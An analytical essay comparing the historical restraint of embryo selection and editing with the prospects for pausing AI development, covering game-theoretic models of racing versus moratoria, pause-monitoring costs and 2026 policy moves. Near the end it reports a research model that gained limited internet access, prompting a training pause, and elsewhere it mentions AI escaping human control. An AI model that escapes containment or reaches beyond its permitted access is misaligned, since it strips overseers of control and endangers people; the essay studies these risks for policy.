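Embryo selection would matter nationally only if most parents gave up ordinary conception. If half of all births came from selected embryos, the cohort average would rise by 2.5 points. A government might well want that gain, but it would first have to persuade or compel millions of women to go through hormone injections and egg collection, and pay for the treatment.

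### The case that enhancement was worth more

Averages may understate the value, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. If IQ follows a normal distribution, moving a group's average from 100 to 105 raises the share above 145 from about 0.14% to 0.38%. With 3.6 million births a year, about the American number, and 2% of them selected, each cohort would have about 180 more such people, an increase of nearly 4%. *New cause area* gives this as the main reason for enhancement, arguing that humanity is short of good ideas and would benefit greatly from more exceptionally able people.

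A commenter replied that the world may have a greater need for people to carry out existing ideas, which would make the average more important. Grace's argument faces a further difficulty because her claim was about competitiveness, and a cure discovered in one country soon reaches others. The benefit to humanity could therefore be much larger than the competitive advantage to the country that paid for it.

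Repeated selection could produce much larger gains. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, repeating this for several generations before anyone was born. The gains from each round would add up, while enlarging the batch of embryos in a single round soon brings diminishing returns. The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from ordinary cells. The technique has produced healthy offspring in mice, according to Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025). Drexel expects it to give parents far more embryos to choose from, even without repeated rounds.

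Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that editing many genes at once could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases. Jerabek and colleagues give the example of coronary heart disease, which an edit to PCSK9 might help prevent. Disease is an easier target than intelligence because a few known variants have large protective effects. Visscher's calculation also assumes safe editing at many sites, which the Columbia team could not achieve at two.

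These techniques could make enhancement very valuable one day, but none is ready to use, so they are not evidence that countries have already passed up something valuable.

### Restraint or inability

Embryo screening is ready for use, and American companies sell it. Drexel reports that Orchid screens embryos for combinations of variants linked to psychiatric conditions and obesity, and that Heliospect Genomics has offered to screen them for intelligence. Genomic Prediction and Herasight try to help customers judge which embryo is healthiest overall, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The industry also has links to editing research. Three of the Columbia preprint's authors work at Genomic Prediction, and Nucleus Genomics, another screening company, supported the research, according to Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open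 the Floodgates"*.

Grace's phrase "barely pursued" is therefore accurate for editing, and apparently for governments, but not for American companies. They began selling selection for traits, which the United States allows, while the scores were still weak. This complicates her argument, because selection works slightly and is on sale, while the editing that many countries forbid does not yet work for enhancement.

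China is the most likely exception among governments. Drexel notes that China's 2021 five-year plan included the goal of improving "the quality of the birth population", and that BGI, a genomics company with heavy state support, has studied the genetic basis of IQ. Drexel sees these as signs of where China is heading, but does not report any state programme to edit or select embryos for intelligence.

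Advocates of enhancement can reply that the technology is weak because stigma kept it weak, which would rescue much of Grace's example. On this view, countries did hold back, but earlier, by not paying for the research. *New cause area* argues that more money could speed up several lines of work. Some scientists do seem to have avoided editing embryos for reasons other than difficulty. Tangermann reports that Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, said Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and called the work a "gateway" to enhancement. Komor also told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

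Stigma cannot explain all of the weakness of genetic enhancement. Companies and governments have spent heavily on gene editing for existing patients, and the resulting tools still damage embryos. Intelligence would depend on thousands of small genetic effects even if nobody objected to studying them. But more spending could have improved the genetic scores used to predict intelligence. If it cost $400 to test and sequence each person, a government could collect data on ten million people for $4 billion, which several countries could easily afford. No country is known to have done this to enhance its population.

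That is better evidence of restraint than the bans on editing, because it concerns something countries could have done. How much they gave up is still unclear. Without repeated selection, even a much better score would have added only a few points per child, and a government could have decided for that reason alone that the research was a poor investment.

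## Whether the same causes could restrain AI

A government could turn down genetic enhancement simply because the gains were small and late, but that reason does not apply to AI. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of up to $740 billion in capital spending for the year. Not all of it is for AI, and spending shows only what companies expect to earn. But that total is about 25,000 times the $30 million that Preventive raised to study embryo editing.

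### Where the two technologies differ

AI also makes money sooner. A company can sell access to a model within months of training it, while an enhanced child would not start work for more than 20 years. The expectation of AI may also explain a little of the recent lack of interest in enhancing people. *FAQ*, an essay by an advocate of engineering the human germline, describes the very common objection that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two, so enhanced children would grow up too late to matter.

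Most of the benefit of enhancement would go to the child, and a clinic can charge the parents only once. An AI developer can sell the same model to millions of customers, who then have their own reasons to oppose a ban. Similarly, readers of Grace's essay pointed out that fossil fuels are hard to restrict because the whole economy already depends on them, whereas governments could slow genetically modified crops with little immediate disruption because the crops were new. Legislators banned heritable editing before anyone depended on it, and it is too late to do that with AI.

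The difference in who is harmed favours restraint in AI. A bad genetic edit injures a child who had no say in it, but not the scientist who made it. An AI that escaped human control could kill its own developers, so anyone who believes in that danger has a selfish reason to stop.

Detection is harder to compare. He Jiankui needed only a small team, and the world learned of his experiment after the twins were born. Training a leading AI model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research. Inspectors would therefore have to find out how the chips are being used, even after counting them all.

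Governments already license doctors and clinics, and China used its licensing rules to convict He Jiankui. American developers need no comparable licence to train an AI model, so a government that wanted to stop them from training one would first have to create the legal power to do so.

Public opinion looks more promising. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Those people want a delay, though, and may feel no disgust. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed* suspected that even a large backlash would not produce collective action, because AI's short-term benefits would be too great.

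### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In *Debate series*, Ben_West (2023) invited researchers and campaigners to argue on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to push for a pause in AI development. Readers were arguing about Grace's genetic example in the comments before the formal debate began.

A sceptic addressed as Gerald asked how a pause could be possible. Someone answered with Grace's list of slowed technologies. Gerald replied that gene editing often goes wrong in other mammals and that birth defects are extremely costly, so countries had good practical reasons not to edit human embryos. The other side thought the real obstacle was "moral disgust of eugenics" and that people could come to feel the same about AI if enough of them were frightened and repelled by the idea of a digital species replacing them.

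Gerald doubted that disgust could explain why countries with different moral views had all refused. A commenter replied that some moral reactions are universal, since nearly every society condemns murder and rape within its own ranks. The commenter was apparently Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who worked on neural networks in the 1990s. Miller had already written *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, which predicts a non-violent movement against AI in culture, politics and business. Elsewhere under Ben_West's post, he argued that a pause campaign might get most of its power from stigmatising reckless development, whether or not anyone could write the pause into law.

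The history of the bans partly supports each side. The memory of eugenics shaped some of them, and countries copied one another, which explains Gerald's puzzle without appealing to a universal instinct. But safety was the more common reason for the bans, as Gerald supposed.

Gerald's better argument was that a society with fewer scruples about AI gets richer, spends the proceeds on more AI, and owns a growing share of the world's assets. Other societies then have to drop their scruples to keep up. Gerald thought AI might return 10% to 100% a year. If it let one economy grow by 10% a year while another of the same size abstained and grew by 2%, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after ten years. The national gains from genetic selection are too small to create this pressure.

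The figures Gerald used to support this were badly wrong. Gerald put the cost of training OpenAI's model at $68 million, its revenue at about $1 billion a month and its profit margin at 10%, which would mean a yearly profit of more than 17 times the training cost. The Information reported in August 2023 that OpenAI was taking in a little over $80 million a month, or about $1 billion a *year*. Its monthly revenue first reached $1 billion in July 2025. The 10% margin was only an assumption, and OpenAI was losing money. In 2023 the enormous return was still a forecast, although investors have since bet far more on it.

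The argument also has a gap that correct figures would not fill. A taboo on superintelligence need not cover every other use of AI, so a society that observed it would give up only the extra growth that superintelligence brings. But the line is hard to draw. One reader of Grace's essay pointed out that each slightly better AI system usually turns out to be useful and harmless, and that nobody knows at which step this stops being true. The rule against heritable editing is much clearer, because a doctor either transfers an edited embryo or does not.

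Another comment on Grace's essay was that governments could restrict biotechnology largely because fear of eugenics after the Second World War had lowered resistance to regulation, which would make the stigma a historical accident. A different reader imagined alternative histories in which engineering humans is "cool" and "exciting", and drew the hopeful conclusion that people could learn to find dangerous AI research embarrassing too. Both may be right about the past, but if the stigma against enhancement depended on well-known atrocities, campaigners may be unable to create an equally strong one against AI by argument alone. Waiting for an AI atrocity to create it would defeat the purpose of preventing such harm.

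### One birth and one superintelligence

Three gene-edited children were born from He Jiankui's experiment, but the norm he broke survived. Even if all three had been geniuses, no country's position in the world would have changed. A rule against enhancement can survive an occasional violation because enhancement would affect a country only if very many people took part.

A single superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage, or escape control and harm everyone. If so, a norm that works almost all the time is inadequate. Suppose ten organisations could build one, and each independently had a 5% chance of breaking the norm. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In embryo editing, the same rate of violations would cause only occasional scandals.

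This is the most serious difference between the two cases, but it has limits. Building the most advanced AI takes far more money and equipment than editing an embryo, so there are fewer potential violators to watch. That may change, though. Otto, a commenter on Ben_West's post, warned that better hardware and algorithms could put such systems within many people's reach, and that nobody yet knew how to maintain a pause for more than a few years. A violation also matters less if others can detect it and respond before its effects become irreversible, and with embryos they have decades to do so.

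### Grace's game

Grace answers the fear of rivals with a simple game that shows how dangerous AI must be before building it is against the builder's own interest. Her argument does not rely on stigma.

Two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, it takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10. A lone builder therefore pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, and loses 10 with probability *p*, which comes to 9 − 20*p*. One side's expected payoffs are:

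| | Other side builds | Other side abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Abstains** | −10 | 0 |

If the rival abstains, building is worthwhile only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is worthwhile only if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* must be below 0.9. When *p* is below 0.45, each side builds regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each side does best by copying the other. When *p* is above 0.9, neither builds. Grace works through the case of *p* = 0.5, in which building alone yields −1 and building together yields −6.

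Game theorists call the middle situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but restraint is risky for a side that doubts the other. Abstaining is the better choice only if the chance that the other side builds is below 2 − 0.9/*p*. That limit is 20% at *p* = 0.5 and 50% at *p* = 0.6, so a slightly greater danger lets a side abstain with much less trust in its rival. Talking to the rival, which Grace recommends, makes trust easier. She adds that if America holds back from regulating only because it fears China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

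Grace says her numbers are made up, and the game's outcome depends heavily on them. She reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. In her game, both sides would build at that level of risk. But the game treats extinction and losing to a rival as equally bad, and extinction is surely worse. If the loss from a catastrophe is *D* instead of 10, the lower threshold becomes 9/(10 + *D*). At a 10% risk, mutual restraint becomes stable once *D* reaches 80, or eight times what the winner takes from the loser. At a 5% risk, *D* must reach 17 times that amount. The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however large *D* is, because a second builder adds no danger in this game, so a side convinced that its rival will build has little reason to stay out.

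This reasoning has almost nothing in common with what restrained genetic enhancement. No country held back for fear that its enhanced children would destroy it, and none needed to trust its rivals, since it could watch another country's programme for years before deciding whether to copy it. If Grace's appeal to self-interest fails, the kinds of laws and stigma that restrained embryo editing would have to restrain AI despite a much stronger temptation to build it.

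Her game also assumes that both sides agree about *p*. Suppose one thinks it is 0.2 and the other 0.6. The first builds whatever the other does. The second would prefer that nobody build, but given that the first will, it expects −7 from building and −10 from abstaining, so it builds too. A third party that put the risk at 0.95 would not build, but would face the same catastrophe. The least worried player can therefore start a race that nearly everyone else considers a mistake. Accurate information would help, as Grace says, but it has to reach that player.

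Even a side that expects its rival to race may do better by going slowly. In one of Grace's more detailed models, unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The first side should still put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the rival being willing to use the other side's safety research.

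### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues developed the same idea in May 2026 for two states choosing between a race and a moratorium. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

Their formulas make a mutual pause stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, assuming two equally capable states, a winner that gains everything, and fairly little uncertainty about the technology. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if *C* exceeded about 8.9, and between those values the states are again in a stag hunt. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is far behind is less willing to pause, because racing multiplies its small chance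 of overtaking. It would keep racing against a paused leader unless *C* exceeded about 4.2.

The "moratorium" in this model is milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins in perfect safety. A real pause might end without anyone having learned how to control a superintelligence. The model also uses the same *C* for both states. Differences in their beliefs are left to future work, although one state's optimism could be enough to start the race.

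Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium at present. They think concern about the danger is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. These are weak evidence of what a state would sacrifice to restrain AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

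Even states that want to pause have to worry about cheating. Gan models a leader and a follower who stop advancing while their stock of computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, partly because it can no longer copy new discoveries. After a two-year pause, the extra computing power cuts this catch-up time to 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to respond to a secret advance. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

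Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. Embryo editing has a slower version of the same problem, because research on existing patients keeps improving the tools that a future violator could use.

### AI restraint in 2026

Some AI developers now ask for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Biologists who supported the bans on heritable editing wanted much stricter limits, but they had far less money at stake.

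OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI tightened its containment and resumed after 11 days. This is closer to what the biologists did at Asilomar, where they accepted safety rules and carried on, than to the bans on editing embryos. Still, it shows that a leading developer can stop without a treaty, at least when the delay is too short to harm it much.

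The US Congress has not yet required any such restraint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The American rules on embryos likewise concentrate on the last step, which is enough because an edited embryo in a dish cannot hurt anyone. But an AI model can do harm before its release, and the one that led OpenAI to pause was still unreleased.
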